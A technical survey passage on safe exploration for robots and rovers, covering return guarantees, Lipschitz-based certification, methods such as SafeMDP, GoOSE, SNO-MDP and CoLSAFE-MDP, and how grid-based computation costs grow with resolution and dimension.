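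To predict untried actions, they assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If the robot once took action a′ in state s′ and landed in s″, then action a in state s must land within

L_s d(s, s′) + L_a d(a, a′)

of s″, where L_s and L_a are known Lipschitz constants. Each past move limits the landing point to a ball of this kind, and the possible outcomes are the states that lie in all the balls. The return operator then needs one change. It adds a state only if some action there has all its possible outcomes inside the current set.

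In one of their tests, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm within 3 units of the centre and gets muddier further out, until at 9 units the robot cannot move. The seed runs from −3 to 3, and L_s = 3. Suppose the robot knows only that a jump of −3 from position 3 lands at 0, and that a jump of +3 from −3 does too. From position 4, a jump of −3 must land within 3 × 1 = 3 units of 0, which is inside the seed, so 4 is returnable. From 4.2, it might land up to 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 units from 0, which is outside the seed but inside the set as enlarged by the first pass, so the second pass adds 4.2. On their grid of 0.2 units, a third pass adds 4.4 and the fourth adds nothing. To get further, the robot has to try a new jump from a state it has already certified.

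The algorithm chooses the experiment it expects to rule out the most possible outcomes per action, counting the actions needed to reach the experiment and try it. This improves on SafeMDP's rule, which ignores travel. Bıyık and colleagues also tried choosing the action with the largest expected growth in the safe set. On hilly ground, an explorer using that rule was still moving around near one boundary after 2,000 actions, with most of the other side unexplored. Their own method did better, although no method found the whole safe set on the hilly ground within 600 actions.

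The guarantee is deterministic. If the Lipschitz constants are right and the robot observes its position exactly, it can always get back. But both tests had a single state variable and at most 139 initial sample states, so they give little evidence about robots with more variables.

### Random transitions with known probabilities

Shinde and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the robot may slip but knows the probability of each result, and that only the safety values are unknown. In the finite version of their method, the return operator must find the states from which the robot will return with probability one, however it slips on the way.

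As before, S is the pessimistic safe set and V the set that the robot wants to return to. The computation has two nested loops:

1. Start from V. Add each state in S that has an action with some chance of leading into the current set and no chance of leaving S. Repeat until nothing changes.
2. Replace S with the result and run step 1 again from V. Stop when the result no longer shrinks.

The first loop finds states from which the robot might return. These can include states where one slip leads to a safe dead end, and the second loop removes those states.

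For example, suppose the robot wants to return to H, and A, B and C are certified. The only action in A leads to H with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3. The only action in B leads to A or C with equal probability, and C has no way out. The first loop adds A and then B, but not C. In the next round C is no longer permitted, so B is removed because its action might lead there. In the following round A is removed because its action might lead to B. Only H is left, even though a robot in A would usually reach H. If B had a second action that always led to A, both A and B would stay, and the robot would eventually reach H however many times it landed in B.

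Each loop can take as many passes as there are states in S, so in the worst case the total number of passes grows with the square of the number of states. The construction also appears to require the robot to observe which state it reaches and choose its next action accordingly, although the paper's definition mentions a fixed sequence of actions.

In simulation, the robot's intended move succeeded only 35 per cent of the time, and otherwise the robot slipped diagonally to one side or the other. Over 80 runs on eight maps, the method reached the goal every time without entering an unsafe state. The 2019 method of Turchetta and colleagues, which plans as if moves were deterministic, reached the goal in 35 per cent of runs and violated the safety constraint in the other 65 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the robot knew the slip probabilities exactly. Even with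 no violations in 80 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as about 4 per cent.

A return guarantee would be hard to keep in the continuous version because no action would be certain to stay inside a bounded safe set. Slips are modeled with a Gaussian distribution, which gives some probability to landing arbitrarily far away. Instead of guaranteeing return, the method accounts for all the places where the robot might land in the GP's prediction, and requires the upper bound on the resulting danger to stay below the threshold. It also lowers the threshold by half the largest step times the Lipschitz constant, to account for danger between two states.

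Over 425 runs per method, violations fell from 49.8 per cent with the 2019 method to 6.8 per cent, and successes rose from 41.8 to 70.4 per cent. That leaves about 23 per cent of runs with neither a success nor a violation. A variant that lowers its safety margin whenever it finds nowhere to go succeeded in 88.5 per cent of runs but violated the constraint in 9.9 per cent.

### Safety that changes over time

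In another version, Shinde and colleagues have a robot arm push its way between objects that it must not tip over. Moving an object changes which positions are safe, so an earlier way back may no longer exist, and they acknowledge that this removes the return guarantee. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) covers safety that changes independently of the agent's actions. Its example is a solar-powered lunar rover that must stay in the light. The results of the rover's moves are certain and known, but the safety value of each cell depends on the time.

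SafeMDP requires a path back to the previous round's visitable set because those states are still safe. When shadows move, those states may no longer be safe, so the rover must instead be able to move to a state that will be safe when it arrives at time t + 1. This makes the definition circular, since the visitable set at time t depends on the one at t + 1, which depends on the one after it.

Wachi and colleagues break the circle with a cautious forecast. They assume a second Lipschitz constant L_t, which limits how fast safety can change per time step, and use the measurements up to time t − 1. A cell s counts as safe at t + 1 if some cell s′ in the visitable set at t − 1 satisfies

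l(s′) − L_s d(s, s′) − 2L_t ≥ h

where L_s now limits the change in safety over distance. With a threshold of zero and both constants equal to 0.1, a cell with a lower bound of 0.5 still has 0.3 two steps later, which is enough to certify cells up to three units away. Without new measurements, the cell's own certificate runs out after five steps.

The system may enter a state if at least one move from there leads to a cell on this forecast list. This condition is much weaker than SafeMDP's because it guarantees only one safe next move, not a path back, and the cell reached may have no safe move after that. The safety theorem covers states that the algorithm picks from its safe set, but does not show that the set always contains a state within reach.

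In 100 random 20 × 20 grids, the method never entered an unsafe state, while a version that ignored time did so in 36. In the lunar test, on a 100 × 100 grid covering one square kilometre, the method took no unsafe actions and the version that ignored time took 17. But the method was cautious, and identified only 43 per cent of the safe states in the random grids and 24 per cent in the lunar test.

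The lunar test was also easier than the real problem because the researchers interpolated between five images to get 200 time steps, which made the light change gradually. They exclude hazards that appear suddenly, but the edge of a real shadow can cross a cell quickly. L_t would then have to be so large that forecasts would certify very little.

### How the later methods deal with the counterexamples

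| Problem from 2012 | Bıyık and colleagues | Shinde and colleagues, finite version | Wachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk adds up over repeated visits | Excluded: a move always has the same result | Answered: return must have probability one | Excluded: a move always has the same result |
| A way back exists, but the system does not know which | Answered: all possible outcomes must lead back | Excluded: the system knows the probabilities | Excluded: the system knows every move |
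| Average transitions hide a blocked route | Answered: the method uses no averages | Excluded: each attempt is a new random draw | Excluded: the system knows every move |

Even when all transitions are known, uncertainty about safety can leave the rover without a return route it knows is safe. If one of two passes is safe but the rover cannot tell which, the pessimistic set contains neither, so the return operator uses neither. SafeMDP and its successors therefore avoid relying on a return route that is not known to be safe.

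The problem with averages may recur when Shinde and colleagues consider unknown objects. They represent an object's unknown weight and friction as random motion, as if each push were a new draw, but a heavy can that barely moves at the first push will probably barely move at the second. They avoid the worst case by assuming that the arm is strong enough to move every object.

Requiring return with probability one solves the problem of repeated risk, but it would keep the rover on the near side of the soft sand forever. *ProSh* (2025) allows limited risk by pairing each state with a budget, which is the expected harm the system may still incur. A rover at the sand with most of its budget left is then in a different state from one that has nearly used it up, so a list of states can again separate safe from unsafe. The list is longer, and the budget covers harm in general rather than specifically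 the loss of a way home. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also augments the states, and it reports that when safety must have probability one, its method becomes almost the same as an ordinary shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

When transitions are unknown, *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) requires a single policy that reaches its target with probability one in every possible environment. The policy may gather information first. In one example, each of three possible guesses is right in only one of three environments, so the system has to take two test actions before it guesses. Similarly, a rover on the ledge could be certain of getting home if it had a safe way to inspect the two paths.

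None of the three set-based methods allows transitions to be both random and unknown, as they were in the 2012 formulation. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) does. It proves that, with high probability, its algorithm never enters an unsafe state and converges to the best policy. To its authors' knowledge, the algorithm was the first with proofs of both for this case. The paper leaves continuous states and actions to future work.

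## How the cost grows with resolution and dimension

SafeMDP and the later set-based methods keep a record for every state, so they need a finite set of states. Using them on a continuous system requires laying a grid over the state space and treating each grid point or cell as one state. Prajapat and colleagues call the resulting computation a bottleneck for practical use. The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of state variables.

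### Counting the states

A grid with m points on each of d axes has N = mᵈ states. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points on each axis, so the number of states grows to (2m)ᵈ = 2ᵈN.

A slow rover needs only two axes, for its position in the plane. The car that Prajapat and colleagues simulate has four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Their unicycle robot has a fifth, its turning rate, because its controls change the speed and turning rate gradually instead of setting them directly. With 100 points on each axis, the counts are:

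| System | State variables | States | States after halving the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover in the plane | 2 | 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁴ |
| Car | 4 | 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Unicycle | 5 | 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |

This grid is fairly coarse. In an area 100 metres across, the points are about a metre apart, and headings are 3.6 degrees apart. Just storing a lower and an upper bound for every state, at eight bytes per bound, takes 160 kilobytes for the rover, 1.6 gigabytes for the car and 160 gigabytes for the unicycle.

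The 2016 Mars grid has 8,400 cells at a spacing of 1 metre. A 20-metre spacing would give only 21 cells, so making the grid 20 times finer in two dimensions multiplies the count by 20², or 400. With five variables, the same refinement would multiply the count by 20⁵, or 3.2 million. The 2016 model also has an extra state for each move, which brings its total to about 41,600. In their 2019 tests, Turchetta and colleagues used square Mars maps with 100 to 150 tiles on a side, or 10,000 to 22,500 tiles in total, but at a spacing of 10 metres.

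With more variables, researchers usually accept fewer points per axis. *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) divides a simulated quadrotor's two position coordinates, speed and heading into 20 intervals each. With three pitch settings, this gives 20⁴ × 3 = 480,000 tiles. For an aircraft with four state variables, the paper uses 25 intervals per axis, or 390,625 tiles. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses a five-variable grid with 122, 82, 72, 13 and 17 points on its axes, or about 159 million points. With 100 points on each of the last two axes, the total would be 7.2 billion.

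### What the computer does after each measurement

After every measurement, SafeMDP repeats four calculations, whose costs grow at very different rates.

Fitting the GP requires factorising a matrix with one row and one column per measurement, because the formulas for the mean and variance contain its inverse. After t measurements, the factorisation takes on the order of t³ operations. That number depends only on how many measurements there are, so a finer grid doesn't change it.

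Once the program has factorised the matrix for t observations, computing the GP's mean at one state takes about t operations, and computing the variance takes about t². Evaluating all N grid states therefore takes on the order of N t² operations.

To apply the Lipschitz rule, the program checks whether each uncertified state is close enough to some visitable state with a high enough lower bound. To find expanders, it checks whether an optimistic reading at each visitable state would certify some uncertified one. If half of the N states are visitable and the rest are uncertified, each check involves up to N²/4 pairs. This number depends on the grid, not on the number of measurements. A program that certifies states directly from the GP bounds, as in the 2016 Mars experiment, avoids the first check but still needs the second.

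The backward search for return paths takes time proportional to the number of moves, so its running time also depends only on the grid. When the dynamics are known, the program can list the moves once and reuse the list, but it has to repeat the search whenever the certified set grows.

The table gives rough operation counts for one round after 525 measurements, the length of the Mars run, assuming four moves per state. The counts leave out constant factors and the extra states for moves, so only large differences are meaningful.

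| Calculation | Growth | 8,400 states | 10⁸ states | 10¹⁰ states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the GP | t³ | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| Evaluate it at every state | N t² | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Compare pairs, per check | N²/4 | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Search for return paths | 4N | 3.4 × 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

On the Mars grid, evaluating the GP takes the most computation, about 16 times as much as fitting it. The pair comparisons take more than the evaluation once N exceeds 4t², which is about 1.1 million states here. At a billion comparisons per second, one check would take about a month for the car and about 800 years for the unicycle. At the same speed, the return search would take 0.4 seconds for the car and 40 seconds for the unicycle, if the computer could hold the graph in memory. Returnability makes these methods more complicated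 than ordinary safe optimisation, but it accounts for little of their running time.

These counts are for a direct implementation, and most of them can be reduced. For example, saving intermediate results can reduce the computation needed to fit and evaluate the GP by a factor of about t, but it requires storing t numbers for every state. For the car, that would take about 420 gigabytes after 525 measurements.

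Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, say that the cubic computation time of GPs limits existing methods to small state spaces or short runs. The cubic term explains the limit to short runs: in their test on a fixed grid of 20 by 20 cells, the running time of a GP-based method rose steeply between 50 and 300 iterations. But the cubic term does not depend on the number of states N, so it cannot by itself explain the limit to small state spaces. That limit comes from the time needed to evaluate the GP and compare states, and from the extra measurements that a larger area needs.

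The unknown hazard may also depend on fewer variables than the motion does. In the simulations by Prajapat and colleagues, it depends only on position, because only the obstacles' locations are unknown. The program then needs GP bounds and pair comparisons for only 10⁴ positions, even for the unicycle. The return search still needs all 10¹⁰ states, because a robot's speed affects whether it can stop before an obstacle. This search becomes the most demanding of the four steps. If the safe speed varied from place to place in an unknown way, as it might on ice, the GP would also need speed as an input.

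### Safety between the grid points

A coarse grid takes less computation but gives less information about the places between its points. The rover on the 2016 grid is always in one of the cells, and the safety theorem covers only those cells, not the ground a real rover crosses between them.

Suppose the 2016 rover used 20-metre cells, and a vertical cliff 3 metres high lay between two cell centres. The average slope would be about 8.5 degrees, within the 25-degree limit, so the rover would try to climb the cliff. With one-metre cells, the 3-metre rise would exceed the limit of 0.47 metres between neighbouring cells, so the rover would not attempt the climb.

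To rule out such mistakes, the certificate has to cover the whole cell. In a cell with sides of length Δ, the corners are the points furthest from the centre c, at half the diagonal, or Δ√d/2. By the Lipschitz rule that Turchetta and colleagues use between states, every point in the cell is safe when

l(c) ≥ h + LΔ√d/2

With L = 0.25 per metre in the plane, the margin is about 0.18 for one-metre cells and 3.5 for 20-metre cells. (If q depends on variables with different units, such as metres and degrees, L has to refer to a distance that puts them on a common scale.)

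The margin can rule out a safe route. Suppose a round robot with a radius of 0.5 metres has to pass through a corridor 3 metres wide. Let q be the distance from the robot's centre to the nearest wall, so h = 0.5 and L = 1. The robot's centre can safely be anywhere within 1 metre of the corridor's centre line, a strip 2 metres wide. Assume the robot knows q exactly at every cell centre, and the cells line up with the walls.

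| Cell side | q needed at a cell centre | Best q if a row of cells is centred on the line | Best q if the line runs between two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.91 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 m | 1.21 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 m | 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

With two-metre cells, the corridor disappears wherever the grid lies. With one-metre cells, it stays open only if the grid is in the right position. With half-metre cells, it is open in both cases, but if the line runs between two rows, the robot can use only the middle metre of the two-metre strip. If this corridor is the only way back, everything beyond it stops being returnable when the grid is too coarse.

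The rule rejects the two-metre cells even though a row of them centred on the line would cover exactly the safe strip. Its margin allows for q falling at the maximum rate all the way to a corner, whereas in this corridor q falls only towards the walls. A program given the direction of the walls could use a smaller margin, but a robot exploring unknown ground usually lacks this information.

As the spacing decreases, the margin shrinks in proportion, but the number of states grows much faster. In two dimensions, halving the margin takes 4 times as many states and up to 16 times as many pair comparisons. In five dimensions, it takes 32 times as many states and up to 1,024 times as many comparisons.

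### Motion that does not land on grid points

SafeMDP assumes that every action takes the system from one listed state to another. A vehicle with continuous motion will nearly always end up between grid points. Rounding to the nearest point would introduce an error at every step, and the vehicle might not be able to follow a return path made of rounded steps.

Mannucci and colleagues avoid rounding by treating each tile as a set of states. For each tile and action, they find all the states the system could reach in one time step from anywhere in the tile, and draw an arrow to every tile that contains any of those states. If the system could leave the grid, they remove the action from that tile.

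The extra arrows make predictions less precise. In the quadrotor task, the tiles are 0.5 metres wide and a time step lasts 0.5 seconds, so a quadrotor flying along one axis at 0.5 metres per second covers half a tile per step. Depending on where it starts, it either stays in its tile or enters the next one, so the graph needs an arrow for each. After four steps the real quadrotor has moved one metre, or two tiles. But a path through the graph could stay in the original tile at every step, or enter a new tile at every step and end up four tiles away. Mannucci and colleagues' model also includes uncertainty about acceleration and turning rate, which spreads the predictions further.

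For this reason they predict only three to five steps ahead, which in the aircraft task is at most half a second. In a typical run, the controller let the aircraft lose height until it came near the lower limit, because until then every state the controller could predict was safe.

The return search also has to change so that it adds a tile only if some action takes the system into the current set from every point in the tile. Bıyık and colleagues use this rule for moves with unknown results. At 0.5 metres per second, a quadrotor flying straight ahead may still be in the same tile after one step. Flying straight ahead could then add that tile only if the tile were already in the set, so the action can never help. The problem disappears if the tile is no wider than the distance the quadrotor covers in one step, here 0.25 metres. A longer time step would also work, but it cannot be so long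 that the model misses fast changes in the motion. Mannucci and colleagues also note that a shorter time step needs a finer tiling.

The number of arrows per action also grows with dimension. A tile shifted by part of its width along every axis overlaps two tiles per axis, so one action can have 2ᵈ successors, which is 4 in the plane, 16 for the car and 32 for the unicycle. The unicycle's graph would then have about 1.3 × 10¹² arrows instead of 4 × 10¹⁰.

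*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) measures how much of the safe set a coarse grid can lose. For model cars about 10 centimetres long on a track 37 centimetres wide, it computes the viability kernel, the set of states from which a car can stay within its constraints forever. It also computes the discriminating kernel, a more cautious version that allows for the errors the grid introduces. One of the grids had points 4 centimetres apart, or only about nine across the track. The viability kernel contained about 35 per cent of the grid points at every spacing tested. The discriminating kernel contained fewer on coarse grids and came close to the viability kernel only when the grid was fairly fine.

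### Measured computing times

Turchetta and colleagues timed their 2019 method on square worlds with 20 to 90 tiles on a side. They report times only relative to SafeMDP, so readers cannot tell how SafeMDP's own time grows with the grid. Murali and colleagues report times in seconds, and the GP-based method they used for comparison took 10.73 seconds to explore a Martian grid of 40 by 40 cells. Neither paper tests more than two dimensions.

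Measurements for larger grids come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes safe sets by solving a differential equation numerically on a grid. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016) reports that a full four-dimensional computation with 100 points per axis took 12.7 hours and 97 gigabytes of memory. That grid has 10⁸ points, as many as the car's grid.

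Memory use works out at about 970 bytes per point, whereas storing a lower and an upper bound takes 16. A likely reason is that the solver stored its results for many time steps. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) gives the storage as proportional to τkⁿ, where τ is the number of stored time steps and k is the number of points on each of n axes. If time and memory grew in proportion to the number of points, halving the spacing would raise them to about eight and a half days and 1.6 terabytes. The time would probably be longer, because such solvers usually need shorter time steps on a finer grid.

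These figures come from a different calculation than SafeMDP's, run on 2016 hardware, so they do not predict how long SafeMDP would take. They also cover only one computation with fixed constraints, whereas an explorer's certified set changes as it takes measurements. Repeating a 12.7-hour computation after each of 525 measurements would take about nine months.

Ten years later, the limit on dimension is still low. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at roughly five or six state variables for grid-based Hamilton–Jacobi methods, and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes. It describes these methods as impractical in real time and suited mainly to offline analysis. The 159-million-point grid in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* was used for this kind of analysis, to approximate the true safe set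 of an example system as closely as possible.

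## Lowering the cost while keeping a finite state space

The total computation needed to explore a grid is roughly the number of measurements times the computation after each one, which grows with the number of states. Researchers have reduced all three quantities without giving up the grid. GoOSE and SNO-MDP need fewer measurements, CoLSAFE-MDP processes each measurement faster, and work on shields, the filters that block unsafe actions, has reduced the number of cells.

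### Certifying only what a task needs

GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), the 2019 method of Turchetta and colleagues, certifies states only when a task, such as reaching an outcrop, calls for them. It works as an add-on to another algorithm, called the oracle, which proposes targets and can ignore safety. GoOSE then proceeds as follows:

1. The oracle proposes a target from the optimistic safe set, such as the outcrop.
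2. If the target is already visitable, the system goes there. Otherwise GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by how useful they would be for reaching the target.
3. It finds the highest-ranked states that a good reading at some visitable state could certify.
4. Among the visitable states that could certify them, it measures at the one with the widest gap between its bounds, ignoring any whose gap is already at most ε.
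5. It recomputes the pessimistic and optimistic sets. If the target has dropped out of the optimistic set, the oracle proposes another one. Otherwise GoOSE returns to step 2.

For example, suppose two visitable cells are expanders. The western cell has a gap of 0.8, and measuring there could certify ground to the west. The eastern cell has a gap of 0.4, and measuring there could certify ground towards the outcrop. SafeMDP would measure at the western cell because its gap is wider, while GoOSE would measure at the eastern cell. If every uncertified state had the same rank, GoOSE would make the same choice as SafeMDP.

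In the path-finding tests, the ranking depends on the estimated cost of a route from the start to the goal through each state. The route must use certified ground up to that state, but from there it may use any ground that might be safe. The cost of the second part gets extra weight, which favours states near the goal.

Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on 800 path-finding problems in artificial grid worlds, where it needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. They then used terrain from 16 places on Mars, with four start-goal pairs on each map. The comparison included SEO, a 2018 method by Wachi, Sui and others that plans for low cost but cannot guarantee finding a path. The table gives results as percentages of SafeMDP's.

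| Method | Measurements before the first path | Cost of the exploration route | Computing time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

If the time per iteration applies to the whole search, GoOSE needed about 11 per cent of SafeMDP's computing time to find a path (0.300 × 0.378). SEO's route had a much lower path cost still, but SEO had to solve two planning problems in every iteration. SafeMDP is a weak benchmark here because it cannot take the goal into account. The researchers also tuned the GP for each site with 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations, which they suggest could come from satellite images.

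GoOSE does not improve the worst case, because the theorem's limit on the number of measurements is still proportional to the number of states that the system could certify with perfect measurements. GoOSE approaches this limit only if the oracle keeps selecting targets that require that many measurements. It also recomputes both safe sets over the grid in every iteration, even when the target is only a few cells away.

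### Stopping when more safe ground cannot help

A rover's goal may be to collect as much reward as possible, such as scientific data, rather than to reach a fixed destination. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) assumes that the reward of each state is also unknown and models it with a second GP. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe area in the same way as SafeMDP, then looks for the best policy inside it. Separating the phases simplifies the second, because the safe area is fixed by then.

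The drawback is that the rover may spend a long time mapping safe ground that offers little reward. Wachi and Sui therefore added a stopping test called ES² (Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety). After each round of exploration, it plans in an imaginary world that favours leaving the certified area:

1. Every state in the optimistic safe set counts as safe.
2. States that are already visitable get the lowest reward that the confidence bounds allow.
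3. All other states in the optimistic set get the highest reward that the bounds allow.

Exploration stops if the best plan in this world never leaves the visitable area, whichever visitable state it starts from. Unless the confidence bounds are wrong, the true rewards outside that area cannot make leaving worth more than it was in the test.

Suppose every visitable cell has a reward of at least 0.6 per step, and a neighbouring uncertified cell might have a reward of up to 1.0. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes each step's reward worth 90 per cent of the previous step's, staying is worth at least 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Moving to the uncertified cell and staying there could be worth 10, so exploration continues. If the uncertified cell's reward were at most 0.5, moving there would be worth at most 5, so that cell would not be a reason to keep exploring.

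ES² is cautious about stopping because it counts a state as safe even if the state has only a small chance of being safe. A second version, P-ES², uses the GP to estimate the probability p that each state is safe. In its imaginary world, a move into a state succeeds with probability p, and otherwise leads to a dead end with no reward. P-ES² usually stops sooner, but it no longer guarantees a nearly optimal policy. Neither test affects safety, because the rover still moves only through certified states.

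P-ES² can go wrong in the same example. Suppose the uncertified cell has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and p is practically 1 for the certified cells. In the paper's equation, the 10 per cent risk applies again at every step, even if the rover stays in the same cell. Moving there for good is then worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, and visiting once is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 6), or about 5.8. Both are below 6, so P-ES² would stop. In reality the cell is either safe or unsafe. If the rover could find out which from safe ground while losing little reward, it could expect about 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The planner that used averages at the rock step had the same flaw.

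Wachi and Sui tested the methods on a 40 × 30 grid of Martian terrain with randomly generated rewards. They measured reward over the whole run, so time spent exploring counts against a method. A value of 1.00 is the reward a rover would collect if it knew all rewards and safety values from the start.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SEO | 0.59 |
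| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action. Most of the improvement came from stopping early, since SNO-MDP without it did worse than SEO. The difference between the two stopping tests is small, and the table doesn't show how much the results vary. Early stopping reduces the number of measurements, but each test requires solving another planning problem over the whole optimistic set, and the paper doesn't report running times.

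### Replacing the GP with a local average

GoOSE and SNO-MDP still use GPs, so each new measurement takes more computation than the last. CoLSAFE-MDP, the method of Murali and colleagues, keeps SNO-MDP's two phases but replaces the GP with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements:

q̂(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the safety reading at state sᵢ, and K is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is zero if sᵢ is more than a distance λ, the bandwidth, from s. In their experiments, Murali and colleagues use a box kernel, which gives every reading within λ a weight of 1, so the estimate is the ordinary average of those readings.

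The program doesn't have to store the individual readings. For each state it keeps three running totals:

- θ(s), the weighted sum of the readings
- κ(s), the sum of the weights
- ν(s), the sum of the squared weights, which the error bound needs

A new measurement y at state z changes the totals only for states within λ of z:

θ(s) ← θ(s) + K(s, z) y

κ(s) ← κ(s) + K(s, z)

ν(s) ← ν(s) + K(s, z)²

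The new estimate is θ(s)/κ(s). For example, a cell with nearby readings of 0.5 and 0.3 has θ = 0.8, κ = 2 and an estimate of 0.4. A third nearby reading of 0.7 changes the totals to 1.5 and 3 and the estimate to 0.5. The update takes the same time after 10,000 readings as after two, because the number of cells within λ does not depend on the number of earlier readings. The method requires a finite state space because every state that may need an estimate must be known in advance.

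#### The part of the error that never vanishes

The estimate is uncertain because the readings are noisy and because they come from other places. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every state and time is at most

Lλ + (σ / κ(s)) √(1 + ν(s)) √(2 ln((2N/δ) √(1 + ν(s))))

where L is the Lipschitz constant, σ the noise level and N the number of states. If κ(s) is zero, the bound is infinite. The second term shrinks as measurements accumulate. The first does not, because a reading taken at distance λ may differ from the true value at s by as much as Lλ, and repeating it doesn't reduce the difference.

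Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. For a grid of 1,600 states and a box kernel, the formula gives:

| Measurements within λ | Second term | Total error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.087 |

The bound never falls below 0.08, even if every reading was taken at s, because the formula doesn't use the readings' distances from s. A smaller λ lowers this limit, but each reading can then be used for fewer cells.

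The limit restricts where the rover can go. In the Mars test, safety is minus the tangent of the slope, and the threshold is about −0.554, which corresponds to 29 degrees. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart and the estimate for a cell is exactly right, the cell's value must exceed the threshold by 0.08 for the error bound plus 0.08 for the Lipschitz step to certify a neighbour. The rover can then extend the certified area only from cells with slopes of at most about 21.5 degrees. With perfect knowledge of the cell, the maximum slope would be about 25.4 degrees.

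#### What the Mars test measured

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, using the ES² stopping test, on Martian terrain around a crater.

| Phase | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring for safety | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Optimising reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Both phases | 35.83 s | 86.58 s |

Exploration was about 14 times as fast, but the whole run was only about 2.4 times as fast, because most of the time went into optimising reward. CoLSAFE-MDP committed no safety violations, while SNO-MDP committed one during exploration. One violation in one test is weak evidence that CoLSAFE-MDP is safer, and Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's settings to reproduce its earlier results.

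They also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many states, 1,979 against 674. But they describe the grid as 40 by 40, which has only 1,600 cells, so the count or the grid size must be wrong, and the comparison of certified areas is unreliable.

The faster computation requires more measurements, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge. This is worthwhile for a robot that measures many times per second on a small processor. But for a rover that drives for minutes between measurements, saving ten seconds of computing does not make up for even one extra trip.

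Replacing the GP removes the two calculations that grow with the number of measurements, but the rest of the algorithm still iterates over the grid. CoLSAFE-MDP applies SafeMDP's return operator to both the pessimistic and the optimistic set. Its theorem gives an upper bound on the number of exploration moves that is proportional to the number of states.

It simplifies the search for expanders by looking for visitable states with a move into a state that is in the optimistic set but not yet visitable. With four moves per state, this takes at most 4N checks, while SafeMDP compares pairs of states and needs up to N²/4. The Lipschitz rule for certifying states still compares pairs.

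### Fewer and better-shaped cells

Researchers who work on shields have tried to reduce the number of cells. Building a shield usually requires a model of the system and a list of unsafe states in advance. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues explain that hard guarantees depend on such a model, and they class the 2016 SafeMDP work among methods with probabilistic guarantees.

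The calculation resembles the return search, but it removes cells instead of adding them. It starts with every cell that lies entirely in the safe area. It then removes any cell where every action might lead out of the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. The result is an invariant set, but it does not guarantee return.

Working out which cells an action can lead to often takes the most computation. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) do this by simulation. They place n evenly spaced starting points along each axis of each cell, simulate every action from each point, and record where the system ends up. They compared this method with JuliaReach, a program that calculates a set certain to contain every possible outcome.

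| System | Cells | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 900,000 | Simulation, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s |
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | Simulation, n = 4 | 19 min |
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | JuliaReach | 41 h 5 min |
| Voltage converter | 7.0 million | Simulation, n = 4 | 1 h 19 min |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | Simulation, n = 4 | 5 h 23 min |

For the ball, simulation was about 130 times as fast, but it can miss an outcome that lies between the starting points, so the resulting shield is not guaranteed to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues tested the ball's shields by choosing random actions in a million simulated episodes. They found an unsafe run with n = 2 and the coarser grid, but none with n = 4.

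The voltage converter shows why passing a test like this does not prove that a shield is safe. On its coarsest grid, of about 310,000 cells, n = 2 produced a shield that passed the test. With n = 3 and n = 4, the program found more possible outcomes, and not even the starting state counted as safe. The shield found with n = 2 existed only because the simulation had missed some arrows between cells.

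In the 2023 method, cells have the same size along every axis. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that allows a different size along each axis. If the unicycle needs 100 intervals for each position coordinate and for heading, but only 20 each for speed and turning rate, the grid has 400 million cells instead of 10 billion. But where safety depends strongly on speed, as it does near a wall, 20 speed intervals may be too few.

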